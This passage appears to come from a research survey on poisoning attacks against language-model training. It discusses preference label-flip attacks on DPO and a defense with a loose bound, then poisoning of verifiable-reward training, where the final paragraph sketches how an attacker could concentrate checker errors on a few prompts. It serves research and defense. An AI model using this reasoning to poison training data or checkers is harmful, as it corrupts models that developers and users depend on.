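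A defender can use the same property, because the possible effect of a flip depends only on the two answers and not on the label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, then bounds how far any K flips can move the weights. The bound can be very loose. With 1% of labels flipped, β = 0.1, 4,096 features and all feature differences at their maximum length, the bound is at least about 2,500, while the target in the earlier DPO example was only 10 away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and add a further penalty on the weights, which tightens the bound but changes the policy even without an attack.

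### Automatically checked rewards

Developers also train language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on RLVR, but no known result gives a minimum cost or feasibility condition for such attacks.

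The closest evidence is about accidental errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites one finding that error rates of up to 20% in the checker left performance within one point of clean training. Another finding it cites is that errors change how long training takes but not its final result, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The paper presents these findings as one side of a dispute and studies how the effects of errors spread between prompts through the model's shared weights.

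An attacker could concentrate the checker's errors on a few prompts. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer and rejects the correct one on one prompt in a thousand, it is always wrong on that prompt, but its overall error rate is low. Because a wrong answer normally earns the minimum reward, the theory of bounded rewards suggests that making the checker reject the correct answer isn't enough, and the attacker must also make it accept the wrong one. That theory treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't show whether shared weights would increase or decrease the amount of corruption the attack needs.
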